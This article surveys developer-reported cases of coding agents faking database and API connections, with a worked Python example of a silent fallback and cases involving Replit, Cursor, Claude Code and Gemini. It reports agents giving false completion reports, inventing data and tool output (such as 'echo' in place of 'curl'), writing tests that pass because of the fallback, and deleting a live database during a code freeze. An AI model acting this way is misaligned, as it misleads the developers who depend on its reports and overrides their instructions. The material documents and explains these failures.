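# Developer-reported cases of coding agents faking database and API connections

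## What is a fake connection, and why can it pass for a real one?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and reports back on a programming task. Since 2024, developers have described on issue trackers, forums and blogs agents that told them a program had a working connection to a database, payment provider, email service or another outside service. In these accounts, the program was showing data that the agent had made up or typed into the code. Such code is a fake connection. Most of the accounts come only from the affected user.

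Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are among the best-known coding agents. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, repeating these steps until the task is complete. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error output, find and edit the relevant files, then run the tests again. It writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. This file is a tool-call log, which records the commands and edits an agent actually carried out.

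Developers mostly read the agent's much shorter closing message. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of a small job, adding a "like" button to a page. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works", and the user then checks it by hand. If the user only looks at the screen, there is a good chance they will miss a fake connection.

### How a program talks to an outside service

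A program gets data from another company's computers by sending requests through an API (application programming interface), which is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Each request specifies the data needed, such as the status of order 1042, and includes credentials that identify the account, usually a secret string called an API key. The service sends back a numeric status code and, if all went well, the data.

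*Errors*, a reference page from the payment company Stripe, explains the convention for these codes. Codes in the 200s indicate success, codes in the 400s a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s a fault on Stripe's servers. A 401 means the program supplied no valid API key, and a 404 means the requested item does not exist. Databases work similarly. The program opens a connection with an address, a user name and a password, sends a query, and gets back either rows of data or an error.

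Whoever writes a program decides what it does after an error. The code can show the user a message, try again, or discard the error and carry on with something else.

### Legitimate stand-ins

Programmers routinely use pretend services. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, gives the example of a shop that emails customers when it cannot fill an order. To avoid emailing real customers during every test, the programmer writes a stand-in mail service that only keeps a list of the messages. In Gerard Meszaros's terms, which Fowler adopts, a stub gives canned answers, a mock checks that the program made the calls it should have made, and a "fake" works but takes some shortcut that makes it unfit for production, such as holding a database in memory. Developers tend to call all of these mocks. Here, "mock" means any stand-in for a real service, and "stub" means a function with the right name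 and shape that does none of the real work.

*Test Double*, a reference page on testing patterns, lists other good reasons to use one: the real component may not exist yet, may be too slow or may have harmful side effects. Its author's team swapped a database for in-memory tables, and their tests ran 50 times faster. Fowler describes programmers who use stubs temporarily, hard-coding exactly the response a test needs and replacing it with proper code once the test passes. An agent that stops after hard-coding the response and announces that the feature works has produced a fake connection.

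Even with a proper mock, a passing test proves less than it seems to. Hora and Robbes (2026) point out in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that a test with mocks only guarantees success if the mocks match the real thing. They examined more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025 and found that agents added mocks in 36% of the changes in which they touched tests, compared with 26% for everyone else. The gap was a little smaller (36% to 28%) in projects where agents were more active. The figures suggest that agents readily use stand-ins, but they aren't evidence of faking, because these mocks are in test files, where mocks belong.

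### Two conditions

Code counts as a fake connection if it meets two conditions:

1. The data do not come from the service.
2. The agent says or implies that they do.

Neither condition requires an intention to deceive. An agent can meet the second without saying anything false about the data, by announcing that the integration is complete. This is a false completion report, a statement that work is done or working when the agent's own records do not show it. Such reports are not limited to databases and APIs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 logged sessions and lists "inaccurate self-reporting" among seven recurring forms of misalignment between agents and developers. In its examples, agents claimed that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that they had not.

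A disclosed mock meets only the first condition. If the agent writes "this page uses sample data until you add your key", the data are still unreal, but nobody is misled about them. A disclosure is harder to classify when the user is unlikely to see it, such as a comment deep in a file when the agent says in its closing message that payments work. It makes sense to judge such cases by the closing message, since that is what the user reads.

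An accidental bug in a real call differs from a fake connection because the service did supply the data, even if the data is badly wrong for the question. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent one commercial search API a series of nearly identical queries. With a range of company sizes written as "51,200", the API returned 28,417 results. With the same range written as "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no range at all. Both responses had code 200 and no error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a similar case from OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, where a misnamed filter produced a count of 611,853 instead of 37,622. The paper's test for this fault is to change the filter's value. If the count stays the same, the API has ignored the filter.

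A bug can also be silent without replacing the missing data. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app that was supposed to notice when a show had started. The production system lacked time zone files, so every minute the code skipped every show without logging an error. The failure still had a visible symptom, because users saw a feature that did nothing.

Researchers have studied invented library functions more than any other kind of made-up code. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, define them as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed, and found non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, depending on the model and the test set. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models described "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that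 does not exist, as real when asked for help with it. A fake connection runs without an error, whereas code that calls a missing function normally stops with one (unless, in the case of a package, an attacker has registered the invented name).

### A worked example

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to show the payment status of each order, live from the payment provider. The agent has no API key. It puts a dummy string where the key belongs and writes this, in Python:

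```python
def get_order_status(order_id):
    try:
        reply = requests.get(PROVIDER + "/orders/" + order_id,
                             headers={"Authorization": "Bearer YOUR_KEY_HERE"})
        reply.raise_for_status()   # turn a 4xx or 5xx code into an error
        return reply.json()        # the provider's real data
    except Exception:
        return {"status": "paid", "amount": "49.00"}
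```

Then it reports that payment status is live and that all tests pass.

When somebody opens order 1042, the function sends the provider a real request, but the provider rejects the key and returns a 401 (Stripe's *Advanced error handling* uses an invalid key as its example of a 401). `raise_for_status` turns the 401 into an error inside the program. The `except` block catches that error, as it would any other, and returns two values that the agent wrote into the code. The function therefore reports order 1042 as "paid, 49.00", and it reports the same for every other order, including ones that do not exist.

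The page shows "Paid, 49.00" exactly where and how a real result would appear. A browser receives finished values with no trace of their origin, so the owner cannot tell from one order that the connection is fake. A whole column of orders at exactly 49.00 might make the owner suspicious. Looking up an order number that does not exist would show whether the connection is real, since a real provider would respond with a 404. Like changing the filter's value, this tests whether the output changes with the input.

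Now the test:

```python
def test_order_status():
    assert get_order_status("1042")["status"] == "paid"
```

The test passes because the connection is broken, since the fallback supplies the word the test looks for. With a valid key and an unpaid order, it would fail. A more conventional test would replace `requests.get` with a mock that returns "paid". That test would also pass, without contacting the provider. It is a reasonable test of how the function handles a good response, but it doesn't check whether the key is valid.

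Some tests check even less. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) analysed 660 runnable test suites that the DeepSeek model wrote, either on its own or within three coding agents. Missing assertions (checks on the mock that the reference test contained and the agent's version lacked) made up more than 44% of the agents' failures in both Java and Python. A test with no checks passes as long as nothing crashes, and the `except` block above prevents crashes.

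The server log is where a more experienced developer would look next, and it is the most misleading of the lot. It contains a line like this:

```
GET /orders/1042 200
```

That log entry looks like a successful call to the payment provider, but it records the browser's request to the shop, whose server did deliver a page. The 401 came from the shop's request to the provider, and the `except` block discards it without logging it. A log of outgoing requests would show the 401 and reveal the fake, but Python's usual library for such requests writes one only if the developer turns on debug logging.

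So the page for any single order, the test and the ordinary server log all look as they would if the connection worked. The evidence is in the code and in the agent's tool-call log, which contains the edit that added "49.00".

### Four forms

"Paid, 49.00" can reach the screen by several routes, and they differ in how hard they are to catch.

In the crudest form of fake connection, the program never makes a call. The function is in effect a stub that returns hardcoded data, meaning values written into the program instead of fetched from a source. Supplying a valid key doesn't change the output, and a log of outgoing requests stays empty. Anyone who opens the file can see that the function contains no request, but many users of these tools never open it.

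The worked example belongs to the second form, in which the program makes a real call and a silent fallback hides its failure. A silent fallback is a second code path that supplies substitute data when the real call fails, without reporting the failure. Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, describes it as a constant habit of Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. It is harder to spot in a quick reading of the code than a bare stub, because the real request is there and may be correct. The fake data can also return after the connection has worked. Once the owner enters a valid key, the page shows real data, but if the provider has an outage, every order shows "paid, 49.00" again.

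Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab found this form in a journal app. Their series of posts, *Why Vibe Coding Fails and How to Fix It* (January 2026), covers "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it in ordinary language and leaving the code to an agent. They built more than 15 applications with five tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The journal app had a "Generate AI Summary" button that was meant to send the user's entry to an AI service and show a short summary as a title. The agent had used a placeholder key instead of asking for a real one, so the call failed, and users saw a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day…". That is a plausible summary if the entry describes a good day.

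DAPLab does not quote what the agent told its user about the feature, so the second condition is only implied by the agent delivering a button with that label as finished work. The researchers also describe a different failure of the same button. The call fails and the screen stays on "Generating…", while the error goes to a developer console that most users never open. This is bad error handling rather than a fake connection, because the user can see that no summary has arrived.

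The third form keeps data in the program's memory instead of the database:

```python
ORDERS = {}                        # exists only while the program runs

def save_order(order_id, status):
    ORDERS[order_id] = status
```

The orders here are the ones the user typed in, so changing the input or reloading the page does not expose the fake. Everything works until the program restarts, and then the orders are gone. Fowler gives this kind of in-memory database as an example of a legitimate test object. It becomes a fake connection when the agent reports that the program saves orders to the database.

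In the fourth form, the agent fakes the connection check itself. The check may be a function called `check_connection` whose only line is `return True`, a green "Connected" label hardcoded into the page, or an "integration test" that runs against a mock. Any of these can be combined with the other three forms, and they mislead careful users in particular, because a developer who asks the agent for proof gets something that looks like proof. A developer can detect the fake by checking the service directly, for instance by opening the database in its own console or looking for the order in the payment provider's dashboard. Stripe's error responses can include a link to the request's entry in the account's log, where a value hardcoded in the shop's code would not appear.

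## What happened in the reported database cases?

Opening the database in its own console exposes most fake connections. It might not have helped Jason Lemkin, whose July 2025 case is the best known and was widely covered in the press, because the agent seems to have put invented people into the database itself. The other cases come from forum threads and a blog post, and the user is the only witness in each. All the cases with a known date are from 2025 or later, so they can't show whether agents did the same in 2024.

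### Jason Lemkin's matchmaking app

Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, an online community and events business for people starting software companies. He was building an app on Replit, a website that provides an AI agent to write the code and hosts the finished program and its database. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that he was using Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

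According to SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he had asked for a matchmaking service that would connect founders and vice presidents, drawing on SaaStr's own database and contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, quotes a Fast Company article that describes the job more simply, as a front end (the part of a program that users see) for a database of business contacts. A matchmaking service needs a list of real people and an algorithm that pairs them, and according to the published accounts, the agent faked parts of both.

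Little of what the agent told Lemkin is public. The Stack notes that he didn't post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so the agent's claims are known mainly from his paraphrase. He complained that the agent was "lying about our unit test" (a unit test checks one small part of a program), but the press coverage doesn't include the test's purpose or the result the agent gave. In the SaaStr guide, he regrets losing hours because he believed features were "working perfectly", though he gives this as a lesson from several apps, not only this one.

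Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, reports that Lemkin's agent had produced fake reports, added people who did not exist, begun overwriting the company's actual database with fake entries, and built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the system appear to work. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin said in a LinkedIn video that the agent had created a 4,000-record database full of fictional people, the figure that most retellings repeat.

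Nobody has published the code, so it is unclear how the fake algorithm worked or where the agent stored the 4,000 fake people. The Register's wording is consistent with a separate database, but Gil says at least some of the fake entries were in the real one. Lemkin's description of the platform makes Gil's account plausible. In SaaStr's write-up of a podcast he recorded after the incident, Lemkin says that apps of this kind use one database for everything, though he had expected separate ones for preview and live use.

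If the invented people were in the real database, the usual checks would have misled him. The program would really be querying the database and getting rows back, and the console would show the same rows. To catch the problem, somebody would have to notice that the people in those rows don't exist.

The press coverage omits how Lemkin noticed the fake data. Gil reports that on day 7 the agent admitted to being "lazy and deceptive", but Lemkin must have challenged it first. The project was about a week old when he complained publicly, so the fake data can't have gone undetected for longer than that.

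### Were the invented people a cover-up?

The case is famous mainly because the agent later deleted the app's live database, after Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the lost data included records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In the common version, the agent then invented people to hide what it had done. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the agent "fabricated data to cover up the error". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) attributes the same interpretation to Lemkin.

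The dates don't fit this version. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* matches Lemkin's day numbers to the calendar, with Day 4 on 13 July and Day 8 on 17 July. Combined with the other reports, that gives this sequence:

- About 10 July (Day 1): Lemkin starts work on Replit.
- 13 July (Day 4): by this point, according to Gil, the agent has produced the fake reports, the invented people and the fake algorithm.
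- 16 July (Day 7): the agent admits to being "lazy and deceptive".
- 17 July (Day 8): Lemkin posts that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports".
- 18 July (Day 9): Lemkin posts that Replit has deleted the entire database. The agent tells him that he cannot get it back.
- 19 July: Lemkin reports that restoring the database worked after all.

The reports all put the fake data before the deletion, but some of their dates differ by a day. The Register puts the complaint about fake data on 18 July, and Gil counts the deletion as day 8, not day 9. In Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom*, Lemkin describes the deletion as happening on Thursday evening, 17 July. Time zones probably account for some of this, since a Thursday evening in California is already Friday in London or Sydney.

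The 4,000 fictional people need a separate argument because that figure comes from the LinkedIn video, not the daily posts. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes Lemkin saying in the video that Replit's AI was lying to him all weekend and "finally admitted it lied on purpose". He uses nearly the same words in an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC, which SaaStr also wrote up. 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025) dates the episode to 17 July, and 20VC (2025) posted the video version at 13:59 UTC, early morning in California. The LinkedIn video is therefore probably a clip from the episode, or at least from the same few days. If so, Lemkin was already talking about the fictional people before he reported the deletion.

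SaaStr's write-up of the 17 July episode also mentions that the AI "deleted his entire database". The write-up has no date, so somebody may have added this after the deletion became news. Or Lemkin may have lost data earlier too, which would fit Gil's report that the agent was overwriting real entries by day four. In that case the invented people could have hidden the earlier loss, but they would still not be a response to the widely reported deletion.

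The cover-up story seems to combine two complaints Lemkin made. On 17 July he accused the agent of "covering up" bugs. After the deletion he wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it". The false statement the press describes from that stage is the agent's claim that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, was impossible. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent directly whether it had deleted the database, it said yes.

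Replit has confirmed only the deletion. Fortune quotes its chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent deleted production data, but the quoted statement doesn't mention invented people. The evidence for the invented people is Lemkin's own account.

SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding*, from mid-2025, offers a more likely purpose for the matchmaking app's 4,000 fake people. Its examples of agents making up data after repeated failures include one that creates thousands of fake user records because it can't connect to the real database. The guide doesn't link this example to the matchmaking app, although the number roughly matches. If the example does come from that app, the 4,000 people were part of a fake connection in the strict sense, and the agent made them because a connection had failed several days before the deletion.

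### The tax-form calculator

In 2025 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, announced in the forum thread *Canceling Subscription for Malfeasance* that they had cancelled their subscription. They had asked the agent for a website "with some calculations", including a calculator, but never explained what it was meant to calculate. Only the agent's apology, which the user pasted into the thread, mentions "sensitive financial calculations like tax forms".

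The agent said that it would build the calculator and later said that it had, but there was no calculator. The agent had put hardcoded values in the browser console, a panel where a web page's code prints messages for developers. According to the agent's apology, these stood in for "actual database values". Developers use the console to see what the code has computed, so the fake values were where this user might have checked.

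The user "found out today", without saying how. As for how long the fake had been there, the thread contains three durations that are easy to confuse:

- Two months is the time the user had spent building the website with Cursor.
- About four months is the time they had been using Cursor altogether, mostly with satisfaction.
- Two days is the time for which the agent had been hardcoding values.

The opening post mentions only the two months, so a reader could easily conclude that the calculator had been fake all along. The other two figures come from a later post in the thread, apparently by the same person. In it, the user says the agent's JavaScript ran without errors and updated some of the database tables, but its results were not consistently correct. After "a few dozen corrections", the agent switched to hardcoding.

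According to this account, the program had a real connection at first and a fake one later. A user who checked the database in the first month would have found it working and had no particular reason to check again.

Other forum members were sceptical, and several asked what the user had told the agent to do. A reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff suggested that the model may have taken the request as a design job, for which hardcoded values would be reasonable. That would make sense for a first request, but it doesn't fit well with code that had already been updating real tables and then went through dozens of corrections. The user did not post any prompts or code, so the thread doesn't show how the agent interpreted the task.

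### Almost a week of mock data

In the thread *Cursor Agent Lies*, another Cursor user reported a fake that lasted longer. The bug report was written on or after 13 August 2025, the build date of the Cursor version it lists. The user had been building programs with AI for about two years and had been working with the agent on a script for almost a week. Their standing rules prohibited mock data, and they say they repeated the ban all the time.

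The agent said it was modifying the script as asked and insisted that it contained no mock data. The user thought the work was going well. Then they had a second AI check the script, as they usually do with Claude or Gemini, and it found the script full of mock data. Worse, to the user, the week's work was missing. The "back-of-the-house" parts, whatever ran behind the screens, were "either garbage or not there".

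The user suspected that Cursor's save function had not been working for four days and that the agent's changes had never reached the file. Despite the thread's title, they didn't accuse the agent of deceiving them. After they restarted the computer, the project was back where it had been before the episode.

A saving fault would explain the missing work well. The agent could have made its edits in the editor's memory, where both it and the user could see them, while the file on the disk stayed unchanged. The restart would then have erased the edits. The same fault could explain the mock data if the old file already contained some and the agent had removed it only in the unsaved version. In that case, the agent's assurances would have been true of the version it was working on, and the second AI would have been reading an out-of-date file.

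The agent may instead have described edits it never made. The tool-call log would show which happened, because it would contain any edits the agent attempted, but the user did not post it. The suspected save trouble also covers only four days of the "almost a week" of work. If both figures are right, the first days' work should have reached the disk, but the user reports finding none of it.

This case also has the weakest link to databases, because the user doesn't say whether the mock data replaced a database, an API or something else.

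### Seven SQL files

Adam Taylor's case has the clearest proof that the agent's report was false, although the database connection was real. His blog post *I Spent 140 Sessions Using Claude Code* describes a database migration, a planned set of changes to a database's structure or contents. The changes were in seven files of SQL, the language used to give commands to most databases. Taylor wrote the undated post in September 2025 or later, because it mentions a document that Anthropic published that month.

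Claude Code reported, "All 7 SQL files applied cleanly — zero errors!" It had never applied one of the seven files, and it had no basis for saying there were no errors because it had not read the error log.

Taylor "almost moved on", but something felt off, so he looked at the tool-call log. The file was missing from the list of what had run. He doesn't say how long he took to check, only that this was session 114 of 140, but his account suggests that he did so soon after reading the message. When he confronted the agent, it found the file and applied it immediately.

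This is a false completion report without a fake connection, since nothing returned invented data. It is no easier to catch from the outside than a fake connection, because the database exists, the program can reach it, and a test query returns real rows. The only thing wrong is whatever the seventh file was supposed to change, which a user would discover when a feature needed it. Taylor doesn't say what the file contained.

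A second incident in the same post is closer to a fake connection. Taylor has a rule that the agent must look up a table's structure before writing SQL for it. This takes a single command, DESCRIBE, which lists the table's columns in about a tenth of a second. When he asked the agent to do this for a table called `gameobject_template`, it told him the table had 32 data columns, but it has 35. According to Taylor, the agent had guessed from its training data instead of running the command.

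That error did come to light by itself, because the agent then wrote SQL based on the wrong number and the database rejected it with a column mismatch. Taylor still spent an entire session tracing the cause. He thought the figure of 32 came from the database and had no reason to doubt it. The agent had invented an answer in place of a query result, much as the fallback in the payment example supplies "paid, 49.00", but it did so in the conversation rather than in the program.

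Taylor also describes a check on 60,000 copied rows that would have passed even if the rows had errors. He collected a total of sixteen kinds of false report and filed them as GitHub issues.

### Data that never reaches the database

The remaining reports describe repeated behavior. In *Feedback on Claude's tendency to produce fallback/mock implementations*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one user writes that they have to tell the agent specifically to put data in the database and "not just in memory", and not to use mock data or placeholders. Otherwise, the user says, the agent "will do this quite often", and even with those instructions they find places where it has done so.

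The user doesn't name an app, quote the agent, or say how they find these places or how long any of them lasted, so it is unclear whether the agent claimed to be using a database. If it only built a program that kept its data in memory because nobody had mentioned storage, that is a bad default rather than a fake connection. The places the user found after asking for a database are harder to excuse.

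Only this person in the thread reports in-memory storage. The original poster complains more generally that Claude produces fallbacks or mock code whenever it isn't sure. They propose that Replit instruct its agent to stop when something fails, analyse the failure, present the options and wait.

A third user says they have caught Replit's assistant trying to add a fallback that affects database records directly, along the lines of "generate UUID if no match exists". A UUID is a long identifier, usually random, that programs use to label a record. Suppose an app looks up a customer by email address to attach an order to their account, and finds nobody. Proper code would stop and report the problem. With this fallback, the app makes up a new customer ID and attaches the order to that.

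The user noticed the code as the assistant was proposing it, so there may have been no delay in finding the fault. If the user had missed it, restarting the program would not have exposed it, although a restart does expose this kind of fault when the data is held in memory. The app could have saved the order to the real database under a customer number that doesn't belong to anyone.

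## What happened in the reported cases with APIs, payments and email?

None of the API cases became as famous as Lemkin's, but one of them matches the "paid, 49.00" example almost line for line.

### Three days of sample data

The case comes from a 2026 discussion on the Reddit forum r/ClaudeAI. A developer started the discussion after months of using Claude Code and called the problem "silent fake success". Two summaries of the discussion give slightly different accounts of what happened.

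In the fuller summary, which has the same title as the original post (*After months with Claude Code, the biggest time sink isn't bugs*), a program was supposed to fetch data from an API, but the API never accepted the program's credentials. A `try/catch` block (the equivalent of Python's `try` and `except`) caught the error and returned sample data, and no one noticed for three days.

AI Productivity's *The Claude Code Problem No One Warns You About* gives a more tentative explanation. It reports that Claude Code wrote the code, ran it and showed data on the screen. It suggests that the call may have failed during development because of wrong credentials, a network fault or rate limiting (a provider's cap on requests in a given period), and that the agent may then have switched to hardcoded data.

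The fuller summary describes a silent fallback, while in AI Productivity's version the agent may have removed the call altogether. The fuller summary is more specific. In its version, the program never showed any real data, and anyone who checked the provider's records at any time in those three days would have found only rejected requests from the program.

Neither summary quotes what the agent told its user about this connection. The fuller one lists "API integration completed" as a typical report when the agent has substituted mock data, but it presents this as a general pattern. It also doesn't make clear whether the three-day case was the poster's own or someone else's. AI Productivity says the problem stayed invisible "until something downstream broke", but doesn't say what broke.

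The account lacks a named service, any code and a first-hand description of the discovery. It's still plausible, because it doesn't require unusual behavior from the agent or the program. The fuller summary also mentions a milder habit, `except: return {}`, which responds to an error by returning an empty result. On the shop owner's page, that would leave a blank where "Paid" belongs, and the owner would probably ask why, whereas sample data would leave no blank to notice.

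A Replit forum user makes the same complaint without describing a specific case. In *How to get replit to stop faking / hallucinating when building?*, they write that when the agent fails to get data through an API, it makes up results "instead of telling me". They would prefer it to ask.

### The domain list that kept changing

Google AI Studio is a website where people can build apps by describing them to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In 2025 a user complained on Google's AI developer forum, in a post titled *Stop using mock data!*, that Gemini kept replacing the data from an API the user had written.

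The API returned the domains and subdomains running on the user's servers. The user wanted an app that would produce a report for each domain, listing its subdomains with a description of each, and let them fill in any missing descriptions. They added the API's methods (the separate requests it accepts) one at a time. For each method, they gave Gemini a working example that used curl, and the results it returned. Curl is a command-line program that sends a request to a web address and prints the response.

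The user reported that adding one method regularly broke an older one. AI Studio would start calling the older method incorrectly or replace its data with mock data that was "completely wrong".

The post doesn't quote any message from the agent, so the second condition for a fake connection is only implied. If Gemini disclosed the swap in its closing message each time, the mock data was only a nuisance. But the user's irritation suggests that they kept discovering it themselves.

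The post doesn't say how the user noticed, but they know which domains they own, so they could tell by looking. A shop owner, by contrast, can't tell by looking whether order 1042 is really paid. The post also doesn't say how long the fakes lasted, but each one probably lasted until the user next opened that part of the app.

The curl examples showed Gemini what a convincing answer looks like, and "completely wrong" suggests that it invented new entries in the same format. If it had pasted the example results into the code, the data would have been correct, at least until the servers changed.

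The tax-form calculator also had a working connection before the fake one, but its agent switched to hardcoded values after dozens of failed corrections. In this case, Gemini replaced methods that were working. The user also reports that once the app worked, AI Studio would remove a side panel, change an icon or delete a button. The agent may have rewritten large parts of the app to make each small change and lost pieces along the way, which would explain all of these problems. Mock data makes a lost API call harder to notice than a lost button.

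### A web check that never contacted the web

In a 2025 thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor was supposed to do a curl check*, a user describes asking Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model running inside Cursor, to check a web page and either confirm that an error was gone or find out more about it. The agent was supposed to use `curl`. According to the user, it instead used `echo`, which prints whatever text it is given, and made up the result.

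The user didn't post the command, but the difference would look something like this:

```
curl -sI $SITE/login | head -1    # asks the site, prints its answer: HTTP/2 500
echo "HTTP/2 200"                 # asks nobody, prints the words in quotes
```

Both commands run without an error and print a line in the terminal that looks like a server's response, but only the first command's output depends on the state of the website.

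The same user had seen something similar the day before, when the agent was working on a login error and was supposed to run a script to test the login. Cursor paused an agent with a "max 25 tool notice" after it had used 25 tools in a row. The user saw about two of these notices, so the agent had probably edited files or run commands around 50 times. The user then saw it editing the changelog, a file that lists finished changes, which it wasn't supposed to do until it had fixed the problem. After that, it used `echo` to print what the test script would have printed if the login had worked.

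In the login case, the early changelog entry seems to have been the first warning. In the web page case, the user doesn't say what revealed the fake or how long it went unnoticed. They write as though they caught it soon after it appeared, which would make sense, because Cursor shows an agent's commands in the same panel as its messages.

Programmers and agents also use `echo` legitimately, such as to print "Testing login..." before a real test. Without the log, we can't rule out that the user mistook a label for a result. The login incident makes that less likely, because the user could name both the script that should have run and the message the agent printed instead. The user had worked with Cursor since August of the previous year and had never seen an agent do this.

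If the account is right, this is the fourth form of fake connection, in which the agent fakes the check itself. It also makes the tool-call log harder to rely on. Taylor caught Claude Code's claim about the seven SQL files because one file was missing from the list of what had run. In this case, the log shows a successful command at the right moment, and the output contains a message that the page works. A reader has to look at the command itself to see that it never contacted the website.

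Later reports describe agents that fake results without even running `echo`. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent page that collects entries from Claude Code's issue tracker, lists several in which the model reported output from tools that had never produced any. In one entry, the agent sends several commands at the same time, and if some are cancelled or the results appear empty, the model invents output. According to the entry's title, it has also invented an instruction from the user. Such a fake should be easier to find in a log than the `echo` fake, because no command matches the reported result.

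### Simulated surveys of the Great Lakes

The most detailed account by far is a thread on Google's forum from August 2026, *This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad*. The user never explains the project but, judging by the file names, appears to be searching satellite data for shipwrecks in the Great Lakes. The data include images with map coordinates and measurements from ICESat-2, a NASA satellite that measures heights with laser pulses. Several tasks are named after one of two real wrecks, the *Cedarville* and the *Marquette & Bessemer No. 2*.

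The user had asked a Gemini agent to process this data, and it had written a progress report full of completed runs. On the evening of 17 August, the user asked how much of the report was simulated. The agent replied with an itemised list, which is the main source for both the original claims and what lay behind them:

| What the agent reported | Its later account |
|---|---|
| A backlog of 27 items at Spectacle Reef | A script wrote invented finds with made-up coordinates and confidence scores. It read no images. |
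| 13,249 queued items processed in 4.13 seconds | A loop wrote mock records with hardcoded confidence levels. |
| An inventory of about 562,000 images, 3.06 terabytes in all | The count and size were real. The scanning speed was hardcoded. |
| Image processing on a graphics processor | A timer printed progress percentages while the script wrote invented finds. |
| A 41.83-minute search for the *Marquette & Bessemer No. 2* | A timer script produced an invented log and coordinates. |
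| A 39.61-minute scan of 2,785 images | The agent wrote a file with hardcoded depths, such as 22.25 metres. |
| A 3D model of the *Cedarville* wreck | A formula in the web page generated the surface. |
| A depth grid of the same wreck | A real program filled a 50-by-50 grid from a formula. |
| An evaluation of priority search areas | A real program evaluated a hardcoded list of sample targets. |

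Only the inventory involved the real files, and even there the agent had made up the speed. In most of the runs, the agent wrote programs that ran and produced results files of the expected kind, which didn't happen in any of the database cases. One of the programs was called `render_cedarville_real.rs`. Checks that the files existed or that the program compiled would have passed.

The formula for the 3D model produces a believable lakebed with only a few terms. It starts at 15, adds a steady slope and a gentle ripple, and subtracts a term that seems to make a single hump. If the values are depths, the hump is presumably the wreck. The picture would have been attractive but contained no information about the *Cedarville*.

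One reported figure should have raised suspicion even without any knowledge of the code. The agent supposedly processed 13,249 items in 4.13 seconds, or about 3,200 a second, but the same report gives a scanning speed of 1.10 files a second. If each item was one image, the job would have taken more than three hours at that speed. The 39.61-minute scan would have looked plausible, because 2,785 images in that time is about 1.2 a second. The agent's timers may also have made some of the fake runs last a realistic length of time. The list doesn't show whether the 41.83 minutes actually passed.

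The user doesn't say what made them suspicious. Before they asked the question, they had already been dealing with simulated data and had a written rule against it. The runs in the list appear to come from a single day's report, so they may have lasted only hours. The user's trouble had gone on longer, since they complain about the whole month and about losing "a ton of time and work".

#### An audit that missed the fakes

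The thread also contains an audit of the user's code, which names seven files and which the agent presents as a complete list of those with simulated data. The user says the audit was itself simulated, and the agent's text gives some support for this, because none of the programs it later admitted were fake is among the seven. If the later list is accurate, the audit missed the web page with the formula, the depth-grid program and the script with the timer.

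Most of what it found was harmless. It flagged mock objects in test files, an artificial grid for unit tests and a program that fills memory with the number 1.0 to measure how fast a graphics processor can copy data. These are ordinary stand-ins of the kind Fowler describes.

The one serious entry concerns a map of possible wrecks. According to the audit, when the map had too few real satellite measurements around a location, the page scattered invented ones at random. The quoted code moves the first six points by up to 0.006 degrees of latitude, about 670 metres, and the others by up to five times as much. It also shifts the depths at random and randomly assigns each point to one of the satellite's six laser beams. Someone looking for a ship could be studying points more than a ship's length from anything the satellite had measured. But the same audit missed so much that the user would have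 to open the file to know whether this code is there.

### The agent sent to clean up

The user then started a new session with what they call "Pro", using the agent in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to deal with the problems left by the earlier sessions. The agent later wrote a post-mortem, dated 18 August, which gives the sequence of events.

The user asked the agent to thoroughly audit the code on all drives, using the user's own system for distributing work among several computers. An orchestrator, the program that gives out the jobs, would pass the audit to other AI models. The agent's first steps were real. It confirmed that the computers were responding, wrote a file describing the job, and then used curl to send the orchestrator a request to set up a model.

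But the agent couldn't find a way to submit the job file to the model. It wrote a document anyway, stating that a group of agents was now reading the code and mapping its parts, and describing the output file they would produce. According to the post-mortem, no such work was taking place.

The agent had based its claim on the result of its curl command, which was an empty reply and an exit code of 0. A command-line program returns an exit code when it finishes, and 0 means that the program itself had no trouble. By default, curl exits with 0 whenever it gets a complete response, even a 404 or 500 error, so the code doesn't establish that the orchestrator accepted the request. Even if the orchestrator did accept it, the request was only to set up a model. The job itself was in a file that the agent had never sent.

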